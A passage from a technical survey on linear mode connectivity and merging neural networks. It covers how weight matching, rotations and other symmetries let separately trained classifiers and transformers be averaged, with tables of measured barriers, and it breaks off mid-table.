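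Zhou and colleagues tested the property on image classifiers by computing, for each test image and layer, the cosine similarity between the interpolated network's activations and the mixture of the endpoints' activations, at mixing shares of ¼, ½ and ¾. The spawned pairs were digit classifiers copied before training, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks copied after 5 of 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 networks copied after 14 of 90 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The matched pairs were feedforward networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the very wide ResNet-20 networks that Ainsworth and colleagues had connected. In nearly all layers of both kinds of pair, the similarity was close to 1 and varied little from image to image.

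A similarity near 1 would mean little if A and B already had the same activations, because their average would then be the same too. The researchers therefore also compared A's activations directly with B's and found them clearly less similar, so the interpolated network does combine two different sets of activations. In pairs trained separately and left unmatched, the midpoint's activations were much less similar to the parents' average.

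Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so it can't show whether a signal gets weaker without changing direction. Zhou and colleagues checked the lengths separately and found the scaling factor c was close to 1 in most cases. This is consistent with the variance collapse that Jordan and colleagues observed, because all these pairs were already linearly connected, and the wide ResNets used layer normalization.

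### What LLFC implies for errors

If LLFC holds in the output layer and A and B each mislabel at most a share e of the inputs, every network on the line between them mislabels at most 2e. Under LLFC, the interpolated network's scores are a mixture of A's and B's scores, multiplied by a positive number. When A and B both give the correct label the highest score, so does the mixture, and the multiplication doesn't change the order. The interpolated network can therefore be wrong only on inputs that A or B mislabels.

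This is a loose guarantee. If the endpoints have an error of 10%, the midpoint could have an error of 20%, a far larger rise than the two points Frankle and colleagues allowed. A tighter result holds for the loss when c is exactly 1 in the output layer. The interpolated network's scores are then the mixture of A's and B's scores, as in an ensemble. Because cross-entropy is convex, the weighted form of the loss barrier is zero.

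### Two conditions that produce LLFC

Zhou and colleagues proved that two networks have LLFC if they meet two conditions. The condition called weak additivity concerns ReLU. If uᴬ and uᴮ are a layer's preactivations in A and B, it requires that

relu((1 − λ)uᴬ + λuᴮ) = (1 − λ) · relu(uᴬ) + λ · relu(uᴮ)

For a single unit, the equality holds whenever the two preactivations have the same sign. If they are 3 and 1, both sides equal 2 at the midpoint. If they are 2 and −2, the ReLU of their average is 0, but the average of their ReLU outputs is 1. Weak additivity therefore requires units in the same position to switch on for the same inputs.

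The other condition, commutativity, concerns the layer's weights, Wᴬ and Wᴮ, and the activations that enter it, zᴬ and zᴮ:

Wᴬzᴬ + Wᴮzᴮ = Wᴬzᴮ + Wᴮzᴬ

The total must stay the same if A's weights receive B's activations and B's weights receive A's. The terms on the right are the ones that cause interference in unmatched networks. Moving everything to one side gives an equivalent form:

(Wᴬ − Wᴮ)(zᴬ − zᴮ) = 0

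The networks can satisfy this even if both their weights and their activations differ. Suppose a unit has incoming weights (1, 2) in A and (3, 2) in B, and receives activations (4, 5) in A and (4, 2) in B. The weights differ only in the first place and the activations only in the second, so the inner product of the differences is zero. The weighted sum is 14 in A and 16 in B. With the averaged weights (2, 2) and averaged activations (4, 3.5), the midpoint's weighted sum is 2 × 4 + 2 × 3.5 = 15, the average of the two.

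The proof works through the layers in order. Suppose that the activations entering a layer of the interpolated network are (1 − λ)zᴬ + λzᴮ. Multiplying them by the interpolated weights gives

(1 − λ)Wᴬzᴬ + λWᴮzᴮ − λ(1 − λ)(Wᴬ − Wᴮ)(zᴬ − zᴮ)

Commutativity makes the last term zero. Adding the interpolated biases then gives the mixture of the endpoints' preactivations. By weak additivity, applying ReLU to this mixture gives the same mixture of the endpoints' activations. The next layer receives that mixture as input, so the same argument applies to it. The argument can start at the input because all three networks receive the same image.

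In the |x| example, the last term accounts for the whole error. For x = 1, the parents' output weights differ by (−0.25, 0.2) and their activations by (0.2, 0). The dot product of these differences is −0.05, and subtracting a quarter of it adds the extra 0.0125.

The theorem gives c = 1 in every layer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small departures from 1 in trained networks to errors that build up because both conditions hold only approximately. They measured the gap between the two sides of each equation. For weak additivity, the gap was close to zero in spawned and matched pairs and much larger in unmatched ones. For commutativity, the gap was negligible compared with the differences between the weights and between the activations, so their product was small even though neither difference was. In ResNet-20, the gap was also negligible compared with that in unmatched pairs.

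The conditions are sufficient for LLFC, but the midpoint's activations can resemble the average of its parents' activations even when the conditions don't hold. Ito and colleagues found that commutativity fails in very wide networks with unmatched units, although the midpoint's activations still point in nearly the same direction as the parents' average.

### How matching could produce commutativity

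When B's units are reordered, commutativity becomes

(Wᴬ − P_ℓWᴮP_(ℓ−1)ᵀ)(zᴬ − P_(ℓ−1)zᴮ) = 0

Weight matching minimizes the difference between the two networks' weights, and activation matching minimizes the difference between their activations. Reducing either difference to zero would be enough for commutativity, so Zhou and colleagues interpret both methods as ways to achieve it. One could also search directly for the ordering of units that minimizes the product of the two differences, but this involves quadratic assignment problems, which are NP-hard, and they left this search for future work.

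Since matching never brings either difference close to zero, Zhou and colleagues also explain how their product can still be small. The weights and activations of trained networks are approximately low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of their size. A low-rank weight matrix maps many inputs to nearly zero, so it is easier to find an ordering for which the remaining difference in activations has no effect. This could also explain why matching fails in narrow networks and early in training. In a narrow layer, the important directions make up a larger share of all directions, and early in training, the weights still resemble random matrices, which are not low-rank.

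They also used model stitching to test how interchangeable the features of spawned pairs are. They passed each image through the first layers of A and fed the resulting activations into the remaining layers of B. Stitching usually needs an extra trained layer to translate between the networks, but they left it out. The table gives the test errors.

| Network | Task | Error of A | Error of B | Error of the stitched networks |
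|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | MNIST | 1.90% | 1.77% | 1.92% to 2.69% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.87% | 7.10% | 6.88% to 11.84% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 8.69% | 8.58% | 8.99% to 13.35% |

The error after stitching depends on the layer where the networks are joined. At the worst layer of VGG-16 or ResNet-20, stitching raises the error by nearly five points, so the features are compatible but not identical. Zhou and colleagues did not stitch matched pairs.

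### Matched networks are still far apart

Weight matching shortens the distance between two networks by only about 7% to 20%, so it doesn't make their weights nearly equal. Ito and colleagues predicted the barrier at the remaining distance from the slope and curvature of the loss around each endpoint. If d is the difference between the weights of the reordered B and those of A, the predicted barrier at the midpoint is

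¼[d · (gᴬ − gᴮ) + ½ dᵀHd]

where gᴬ and gᴮ are the slopes of the loss at the two endpoints and H is the average of their second derivatives. The slopes should be small after training, which leaves roughly ⅛ dᵀHd. This is the height one would reach by starting at the bottom of either network's own bowl and following its curve to the midpoint.

The table compares the predictions with the measured barriers. Ito and colleagues measured the loss only at the midpoint, so a negative barrier means the midpoint's loss was below the average of the endpoints' losses.

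| Network | Task | Distance before matching | Distance after matching | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 4 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 2.96 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.52 | 0.167 |
| Feedforward | Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 0.93 | −0.183 |
| Feedforward | MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 0.04 | −0.033 |

Only the MNIST prediction is roughly accurate. The other networks are too far apart for the loss near the endpoints to predict the loss between them, so proximity can't explain their low barriers.

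This challenges Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why commutativity holds, but not their measurements showing that it does. Ito and colleagues also criticized the low-rank explanation. One version of it assumes that A's and B's weights give the same result when applied to the same activations from either network. But both networks receive the same image, so every layer of A would then produce the same activations as the corresponding layer of B. Averaging would work trivially, and this would leave unexplained why matching makes the layers' outputs so similar. Zhou and colleagues' control also rules out an exact version of this assumption, because A's and B's activations differed. Ito and colleagues added that low-rank activations help only if they lie along the directions that matching aligns.

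### Aligning the strongest directions

Ito and colleagues' own explanation is that weight matching lines up the strongest directions of the weight matrices. The singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ the corresponding output direction and sᵢ their strength (the singular value). With both networks' weights written this way, minimizing the distance between them is the same as maximizing the sum, over all layers and all pairs of directions i and j, of

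sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · P_ℓuⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P_(ℓ−1)vⱼᴮ)

Weight matching favors the strongest directions because the strengths of two aligned directions multiply. Aligning two directions of strength 10 therefore counts 100 times as much as aligning two of strength 1.

Two layers can do nearly the same thing while their weights remain far apart. Suppose each layer has one direction of strength 10 and 300 directions of strength 1, so the squares of its weights add up to 100 + 300 = 400. If the directions in the two layers are unrelated, the layers are √800 (about 28.3) apart. Aligning only the strongest direction reduces the distance by 13%, to √600 (about 24.5), but the two layers now give the same output for inputs along that direction.

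Networks trained from different seeds have almost the same strengths in their hidden layers. Ito and colleagues found that the strengths in the output layers differed by roughly a constant factor, which changes a network's confidence but not its predicted labels.

The researchers measured alignment with a score that equals 1 when all the directions coincide. Without matching, the score between two networks was almost zero. After weight matching, it reached at most about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, counting only directions with at least 0.3 times the greatest strength in the network. This is fairly low, but the midpoint was better aligned with each parent than the parents were with each other. For the feedforward networks, the score between the midpoint and a parent exceeded 0.8. When the researchers also counted the weaker directions, matching made no difference to how well the midpoint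 aligned with its parents.

Ito and colleagues' explanation may also explain why wide networks are easier to match. As VGG-11 and ResNet-20 got wider, a smaller share of their directions was strong, and the activations lay more closely along those directions. Weight matching then had fewer important directions to align, and it aligned them better, even though alignment over all directions got worse. Stronger weight decay and higher learning rates also reduced the share of strong directions. Merged networks had the lowest loss when that share was small and the original networks were good.

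Aligning the strong directions isn't always enough to make the midpoint accurate. For ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, weight matching reduced the distance between the parents by 27%, more than for any of the smaller networks. The alignment score rose to about 0.5 between the parents and about 0.9 between the midpoint and each parent. Yet the midpoint's accuracy was 40.2%, compared with about 75.8% for the parents. Ito and colleagues attribute this to the activations, which lie mostly along the strong directions in the smaller networks but not consistently in the ResNet-50 networks. They expect wider networks to solve this problem but did not train any. Jordan and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 networks of twice the standard width are consistent with this, though a large barrier remained.

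### What happens with a third network

Searching for the lowest midpoint loss leaves the strong directions almost unaligned, with alignment scores of 0.04 for VGG-11 and 0.01 for ResNet-20. Ito and colleagues call this search the straight-through estimator, although they used Sinkhorn matching for it.

The lack of alignment explains why weight matching did better when B and C were each matched to A and then averaged with each other. The table shows how many points of accuracy the midpoint lost in each case.

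| Network | Task | A and B, weight matching | B and C, weight matching | A and B, loss search | B and C, loss search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 34.5 |
| Feedforward | Fashion-MNIST | 1.9 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| Feedforward | MNIST | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Weight matching aligns the strong directions of B and C with those of A, so B and C are also partly aligned with each other, and their score is clearly above zero. Even with weight matching, averaging B and C usually lowered accuracy about twice as much as averaging A and B. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that matching two networks through a third works less well than matching them directly.

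It is less clear whether LLFC itself depends on aligned directions. Zhou and colleagues also found LLFC in feedforward networks matched with Ainsworth and colleagues' straight-through estimator, but that method starts from the weight matching solution, so the strong directions may already have been aligned.

### What theory can guarantee

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, proved that reordering units can connect trained networks with one hidden layer if the layer is wide enough. Their proof uses a known result that when very wide layers are trained in small steps, the units' weights evolve almost independently, as if each unit had been drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for every seed. Two trained networks are therefore like two large samples from one population. If two crowds of a thousand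 people from the same city line up by height, nearly everyone will stand opposite someone of about the same height. Likewise, nearly every unit in A has a close partner in B.

For any chosen tolerance, if A and B are wide enough, their units can very probably be ordered so that, at every point on the line, the interpolated network's output is within that tolerance of the weighted average of A's and B's outputs for almost every input. If the loss is squared error, the barrier is then also below any chosen tolerance.

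The theorem requires both networks to train for the same length of time, with starting weights drawn from the same distribution. The learning rate must be small, with a limit that depends on the width. The activation function must be bounded, so the sigmoid qualifies and ReLU doesn't, although Ferbach and colleagues say this condition can be relaxed. A theorem in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) does cover ReLU, but it doesn't identify an ordering of the units or establish that a straight line connects the networks.

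For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues had to assume that the weights of different units in a layer are independent. This is true before training, but they leave open whether it remains true afterwards, and Ito and colleagues think it unlikely. Even with this assumption, the required width grows extremely fast with depth. For a tolerance ε, each layer needs roughly

(1/ε)^(required width of the previous layer)

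units. With 5 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first hidden layer needs 100,000 units and the second needs 10^100,000. For one hidden layer and 784 inputs, halving the tolerance takes about 10^236 times as many units. That is a big improvement on the 10^473 implied by Entezari and colleagues' theorem for untrained networks, but still impossible in practice.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the growth is unavoidable under these assumptions. When weights are spread over many directions, even the best match for a unit is usually far from it. The required width is much smaller if the weights lie close to a few directions, because the exponent then depends on the number of those directions.

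They tested this idea on MNIST using networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. The barrier tended to be higher when the weights or activations used for matching were spread over more directions. The pattern was less clear at the highest learning rate and for networks trained with Adam.

The theory also led them to a new version of weight matching, which counts weight differences more heavily along the directions that A's activations use most. For networks trained with SGD, it consistently beat ordinary weight matching. However, the ordinary version in this comparison matched only each layer's incoming weights, and the new one needs data to measure the activations. The improvement fits Ito and colleagues' argument that weight differences matter only along the directions that activations use.

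Other theoretical results show why such theorems need assumptions about training. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) analyzes ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. When the imitation is perfect, each active unit copies part or all of one teacher unit. Two perfect imitators are linearly connected only if active units in the same position copy the same teacher unit. Suppose the teacher has two units and perfect imitators A and B have four each. If three of A's units copy the teacher's first unit and one copies the second, while B has the opposite split, then in any ordering at least two positions hold units that copy different teacher units. No reordering can therefore linearly connect A and B.

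*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily high when units can be rescaled without changing the network's output. If matching units in two networks differ in scale by a factor of 100, averaging them multiplies their contribution by 25.5. Under further assumptions, this holds even if the units in the first two layers can be reordered, but the proof doesn't cover reordering the other layers. SGD is unlikely to produce such extreme differences because it tends to balance each unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

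## Does matching work for transformers?

Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, are harder to match than the feedforward and convolutional networks in the experiments described so far. Researchers have removed the barrier between small vision transformers, and most of it between small language models, but they had to do more than reorder units.

### Changes that leave the output the same

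A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. As in a ResNet, every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately.

A feedforward layer computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the activation function. This is the same as a small network with one hidden layer, so its units can change places:

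W₂Pᵀφ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁)

An attention layer has several heads that work side by side, each with four tables of weights: Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). If each row of X is one token's stream, a head computes

head(X) = softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ) · XVO

leaving out a constant inside the softmax. The softmax turns scores into shares, which determine how much each token takes from every other token. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter:

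head₁(X) + head₂(X) = head₂(X) + head₁(X)

Inside a head, only the products QKᵀ and VO affect the output. For any invertible tables G and H,

(QG)(G⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ and (VH)(H⁻¹O) = VO

Attention heads and LoRA updates have the same symmetry, so averaging a head's four weight matrices separately can ruin the head, just as averaging the factors of LoRA updates can ruin the update. In a head that is 64 numbers wide, G and H are 64 × 64 matrices, each with 4,096 entries that can vary almost freely.

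Some transformers have less freedom. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which puts a table Eₙ between Q and Kᵀ, where n is the distance between two tokens. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, work out what this does to the symmetry. The change by G now cancels only if G and Eₙ can trade places:

QG · Eₙ · G⁻¹Kᵀ = Q · Eₙ · Kᵀ if GEₙ = EₙG

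Eₙ rotates separate pairs of coordinates by different angles, so G can only rotate and rescale each pair. G therefore has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Eₙ does not restrict H.

The residual stream allows another change. Let R be a rotation or reflection, so that RᵀR is the identity. Every layer that writes to the stream multiplies its output by R, and every layer that reads the stream multiplies its input weights by Rᵀ. If W is a table that reads the normalized stream, then

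WRᵀ · norm(Rz) = WRᵀR · norm(z) = W · norm(z)

This works only if rotating the stream before normalization has the same effect as rotating it afterwards.

### What normalization forbids

RMSNorm, a common normalization layer, divides the stream by the typical size of its entries. A rotation doesn't change the length of the stream, so rotating is safe with RMSNorm. Layer normalization, which BERT and GPT-2 use, first subtracts the mean of the entries, and a rotation changes that mean. For example, subtracting the mean from (1, 1) gives (0, 0). Rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), and subtracting the mean then gives (−0.71, 0.71). Layer normalization also multiplies each entry by its own learned constant, and a rotation mixes entries with different constants. Reordering the entries is still safe if their constants move with them.

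Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, get around this by moving the subtraction of the mean into the weights that write to the stream and the learned constants into the weights that read from it. The rewritten network computes the same function with RMSNorm, so its stream can be rotated. However, the straight line then connects two rewritten networks, and Tran and colleagues regard this as a variant of linear mode connectivity.

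Reordering the entries of the residual stream may not be enough to match two transformers, because no activation function acts on those entries one at a time. Training is therefore less likely to give each entry its own feature, and two networks may store the same features along different directions. If B's stream is A's stream rotated by 45 degrees, each of B's entries mixes two of A's, and no reordering can separate them.

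If B is a copy of A with a rotated stream, averaging the two can lose much of the signal passed between layers. A high-dimensional rotation splits into rotations of separate planes, each by its own angle θ. Ignoring normalization, when one averaged layer writes a signal and another reads it, the signal keeps (1 + cos θ)/2 of its size in each plane, the same factor as for rotated LoRA adapters. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, half the signal is lost on average, and some planes lose nearly all of it. Theus and colleagues found roughly this even spread in the rotations that best aligned separately trained vision transformers.

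### Early attempts with soft matching and BERT

Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, extended Singh and Jaggi's optimal transport method to transformers. That method passes a matching plan from each layer to the next. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the plans for the output and the stream must be combined. The researchers weighted the two plans either equally or in proportion to the size of the corresponding activations. They also matched the units of all attention heads together, since the heads of two networks may not correspond one to one.

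In tests on vision transformers, with datasets from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, and on BERT, one-to-one matching did worse than soft matching, which can blend several units. The opposite is true for feedforward and convolutional networks. The transformer result fits the idea that reordering units is too narrow a form of matching, but soft matching can also change what the network being matched computes.

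The merged networks did better than plain averages. They beat their parents by about 1%, but only after brief further training. The result shows that a matched average is a good place to resume training, but it doesn't show that a path of low loss connects the parents.

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, matched units whose activations correlate. They tested BERT models trained to predict hidden words, and others fine-tuned on a language understanding benchmark. Matching consistently gave lower barriers than plain averaging. But according to Theus and colleagues, neither this method nor that of Imfeld and colleagues removed the barrier completely.

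### Rotating the residual stream

Theus and colleagues were the first to report a zero barrier between separately trained transformers. They trained four vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Each had six layers, a stream of 256 numbers per token and, going by these dimensions, about 3 million weights. They also trained two small GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus. Each had six layers and about 19 million weights, not counting the tables that translate between tokens and the stream.

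Their weight matching method chooses one rotation for the whole stream, one ordering of the heads in each attention layer and one ordering of the units in each feedforward layer. It compares heads by their products QKᵀ and VO, which don't depend on G and H. A second method, learned matching, starts from the matching this gives and adjusts the rotation and the orderings by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint. The table gives the barriers in test loss.

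| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The activation matching here is Verma and Elbayad's method, which hardly helped the language models. Learned matching did much better when it could rotate the stream than when it could only reorder it. Weight matching on CIFAR-10 also did much better with rotations, which lowered the barrier steadily over five rounds, while reorderings gave no significant improvement.

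For the language models, a barrier of 4.35 divides the probability of the correct next token by about 77 on average, and a barrier of 0.41 divides it by about 1.5. The midpoint after learned matching is therefore a working language model, but clearly worse than its parents.

Learned matching has an advantage over the other methods because it uses training data and directly lowers the loss it is later judged on. For the vision transformers, it can adjust 32,640 numbers in the rotation. But rotating the stream doesn't change what B computes, so the method isn't simply training a better network. It also stays close to the weight matching solution. The orderings of heads and units hardly changed, and the rotation mostly changed by less than 45 degrees in each plane.

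When learned matching started from weight matching, the barrier on CIFAR-10 disappeared within one or two passes through the data, but without that start it was still there after 15. Guerrero Peña and colleagues had suggested measuring the loss at random points along the whole line, but for these transformers that left a high barrier near the midpoint. Sampling only mixing shares between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better.

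The method treats the products QKᵀ and VO as a head's weights, which avoids the mismatch between G and H. As with LoRA products, however, the averaged head may not fit into the original four tables.

Rotations can also align networks of different widths, because a stream of 256 numbers fits into one of 512 without changing lengths or angles. Theus and colleagues tried this with two vision transformers. The loss rose near the smaller network, but some mixtures closer to the larger one had no barrier.

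### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some transformers replace a feedforward layer with a mixture of experts, which contains several small feedforward networks and a gate that scores them for each token. In a dense mixture, the output is the sum of the experts' outputs, weighted by the softmax of their scores. A sparse mixture uses only the few experts with the highest scores. The experts can be reordered without changing the output if their gate weights move with them, and so can the units inside each expert.

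Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, match the experts first and then the units inside each pair of experts. Before the second step, the units of two experts are still in unrelated orders, so one can't compare their weights directly. The researchers instead compare a product that doesn't depend on the order. If A is an expert's table of incoming weights, then

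(PA)ᵀ(PA) = AᵀPᵀPA = AᵀA

They also tried pairing experts by their gate weights, which worked about as well.

They tested the method on pretrained vision transformers and GPT-2 models with up to 12 layers. They replaced one or all of the feedforward layers with randomly initialized mixtures, then trained only the new parts, using different seeds. The image datasets ranged from MNIST to ImageNet, and the text datasets included WikiText-103 and One Billion Word. After matching, they found low-loss lines in every setting. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with one replaced layer, matching reduced the barrier to about 4% to 11% of its original size.

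The order of the experts strongly affected the barrier. With four experts there are 24 orders, so the researchers could try them all. A poor order gave a barrier almost as high as no matching, even after they had matched the units inside the experts. The order their method chose usually ranked between second and fifth, and its barrier was close to the lowest.

Only the new layers of these networks were trained separately. All copies shared the same frozen weights elsewhere, so each entry of the stream had the same meaning in every copy, and the method did not have to handle rotated streams. The experiments show that the method can match experts, but they do not show that it can match two whole models.

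### Replacing one attention layer or the whole model

Tran and colleagues ran similar tests on attention in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, and also trained whole models from different seeds. Their method matches heads by comparing their products, then looks for the G and H that bring each pair of heads closest together. It uses ordinary weight matching for feedforward layers. As they describe it, the method doesn't rotate the stream.

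They started by replacing only the first attention layer of six-layer vision transformers and BERT models. Each layer had four heads, and the tests used two image datasets and two text datasets. Reordering the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the barrier measured without matching. Also rotating the coordinates inside each head left 10% to 16%, and allowing any invertible change of those coordinates left 7% to 12%. Most of the mismatch between these attention layers was therefore inside the heads, and reordering the heads can't remove it.

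When the researchers retrained whole models, matching connected them only on small datasets. It failed for vision transformers on ImageNet and for language models on WikiText-103, Enwik8 (text from Wikipedia) and One Billion Word, although they tried many head orderings and seeds. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for linear connectivity.

The missing rotation may be another reason, since Theus and colleagues found a much lower barrier between their language models when they rotated the stream. One method aligns the inside of each head but not the stream, while the other rotates the stream but bypasses the inside of the heads by working with products.

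### Models trained with AdamW and with Muon

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which solutions training finds. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, is the standard choice for language models. Muon is a newer optimizer that changes each weight table about equally strongly in all directions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with each optimizer and compared them in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*.

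The experiments used six-layer GPT-2 models with 30.5 million weights. Only about 5 million of these are in the layers, and most of the rest are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Each model trained for 15,000 steps on about 983 million tokens from one of five text datasets.

Averaging two models without matching gave a substantial barrier. The researchers then applied the method of Theus and colleagues, including the rotation of the stream, and interpolated in a straight line. They also tried a bent path, made of a straight line from A to a third network, C, and another from C to the matched B. They trained C and the matching together to lower the loss along this path. The table gives the barriers in validation loss for pairs of models trained with the same optimizer.

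| Optimizer and path | Enwik8 | WikiText-103 | Stories | BookCorpus | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, straight | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| AdamW, bent | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Muon, straight | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Muon, bent | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The barrier of 0.34 on BookCorpus is close to the 0.41 that Theus and colleagues measured on the same dataset. It is still large in practice. When Zhang and colleagues trained an AdamW model on BookCorpus with a learning rate 40 times too low, the loss rose by only 0.18.

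The bent paths are much better but, like the curved paths of Garipov and colleagues, provide little evidence about merging. C has as many adjustable weights as a whole model, and on three of the five datasets its training took about as many passes through the data as pretraining. One would expect a newly trained network to reach a similarly low loss.

The two optimizers produced different weight spectra, or sets of strengths in the singular value decomposition. Zhang and colleagues summarized each spectrum by its stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest. The stable rank is 1 if a single direction holds all the strength, and higher if many directions share it. AdamW models had a few directions much stronger than the rest and a stable rank of 60.6, while Muon models had a more even spectrum and a stable rank of 139.9. These measurements come from larger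 models with eight layers and a stream of 1,024 numbers. The paper gives their size as about 50 million weights, but the stated dimensions imply about 150 million.

Reordering or rotating a weight matrix doesn't change its singular values, so matching by these operations can't give an AdamW model the spectrum of a Muon model. A bent path still connected the two models. Along this path, the stable rank rose steadily from 60.6 to 139.9, and the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, compared with 3.51 and 3.48 at the endpoints. The spectrum hardly changed on paths between two models trained with the same optimizer.

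Ito and colleagues argue that networks are easier to match when a few strong directions dominate their weights. Muon's even spectra should then make matching harder, but in the table above, Muon's straight-line barriers are slightly lower than AdamW's on every dataset. The explanation may not apply to transformers, or learned matching may depend less on the strong directions than weight matching does.

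Zhang and colleagues also proved results about networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Earlier work shows that AdamW tends towards solutions that limit the largest single weight, while Muon tends towards solutions that limit how much each table of weights can stretch an input. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the layer is wide enough, a path of zero loss connects any two zero-loss solutions that respect the same limit. They also constructed a dataset for networks with only two hidden units on which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½, even if the units are reordered. The GPT-2 experiments showed no sign of such a barrier.

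### How large the tested models are

None of these experiments successfully averaged two separately pretrained language models of practical size. Apart from the small datasets on which Tran and colleagues found connectivity, the only zero barriers between transformers trained separately from start to finish on a named task were between vision transformers with 3 million weights, trained on CIFAR. Matching left a barrier between all the separately pretrained GPT-2 models whose straight-line barriers were measured, which had tens of millions of weights, and between standard BERT models, which have about 110 million. Language models in everyday use have billions. Theus and colleagues used small models because they had limited computing resources, and left larger ones for future work.

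The failures don't prove that matching large language models is impossible. Tran and colleagues point out that a proof would require a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer and a way to show that a search had found the best match, and neither exists.

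## Can separately trained networks be averaged without matching?

Nobody has yet matched two large language models well enough to average them, so a way to avoid matching would be useful. Two approaches have worked for small networks. One is to make the networks so wide that they hardly interfere with each other when averaged. The other is to change the architecture before training so that each unit takes on the same role in every run.

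### Averaging very wide networks

Ito and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds at a range of widths and averaged their weights without reordering units. Wider networks had more accurate midpoints. The table compares midpoints with and without weight matching at large widths: 8,192 units per hidden layer for the feedforward networks, 16 times the standard width for VGG-11, and 32 times for ResNet-20. Each number is a mean over three pairs, and the loss barriers use temperature calibration.

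| Network | Task | Accuracy lost, unmatched (points) | Accuracy lost, matched (points) | Loss barrier, unmatched | Loss barrier, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Feedforward | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The unmatched midpoints did better in three of the four settings. But the results varied a lot between pairs, so the table is better evidence that very wide networks don't need matching than that matching harms them. According to the paper's appendix, matching tends to lower the barrier at every width, which doesn't fit these three rows. The unmatched barriers are small but not zero. By Frankle and colleagues' two-point allowance, only the MNIST and VGG-11 pairs would count as connected.

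When the researchers randomly shuffled the units of two very wide networks before averaging them, the averaged network was still accurate. This supports the conclusion that the order of the units stops mattering. With enough width, the barrier also disappeared on CIFAR-100, a harder task.

### Why the matched ResNets did worse than in earlier work

Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between matched ResNet-20 networks of the same width on the same task, but the matched pairs in the table above lost 5.1 points. Part of the disagreement is because the two groups measured different things. Ainsworth and colleagues measured the loss without calibration, which can hide a drop in accuracy if the midpoint is less overconfident than its parents. In an earlier analysis by Ito's group, matched VGG-11 pairs had almost no loss barrier but still lost accuracy. Calibration removes the midpoint's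 advantage because it also corrects the parents' overconfidence.

The networks also differed in their normalization. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalization, while Ito and colleagues used batch normalization and recomputed its statistics after averaging. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Jordan and colleagues found almost no barrier between matched ResNet-20 networks with batch normalization at only 16 times the standard width. Different training settings or matching methods may explain the rest.

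The choice of metric matters in the other direction for the unmatched networks. Their midpoints have a high loss before calibration, so these networks would fail the test that Ainsworth and colleagues' matched networks passed.

### How two networks can fit into one set of weights

A small example shows why unmatched networks can average well. Networks A and B each have four hidden units and compute |x|, but A uses only the first two units and B only the last two.

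| | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x = 2 |
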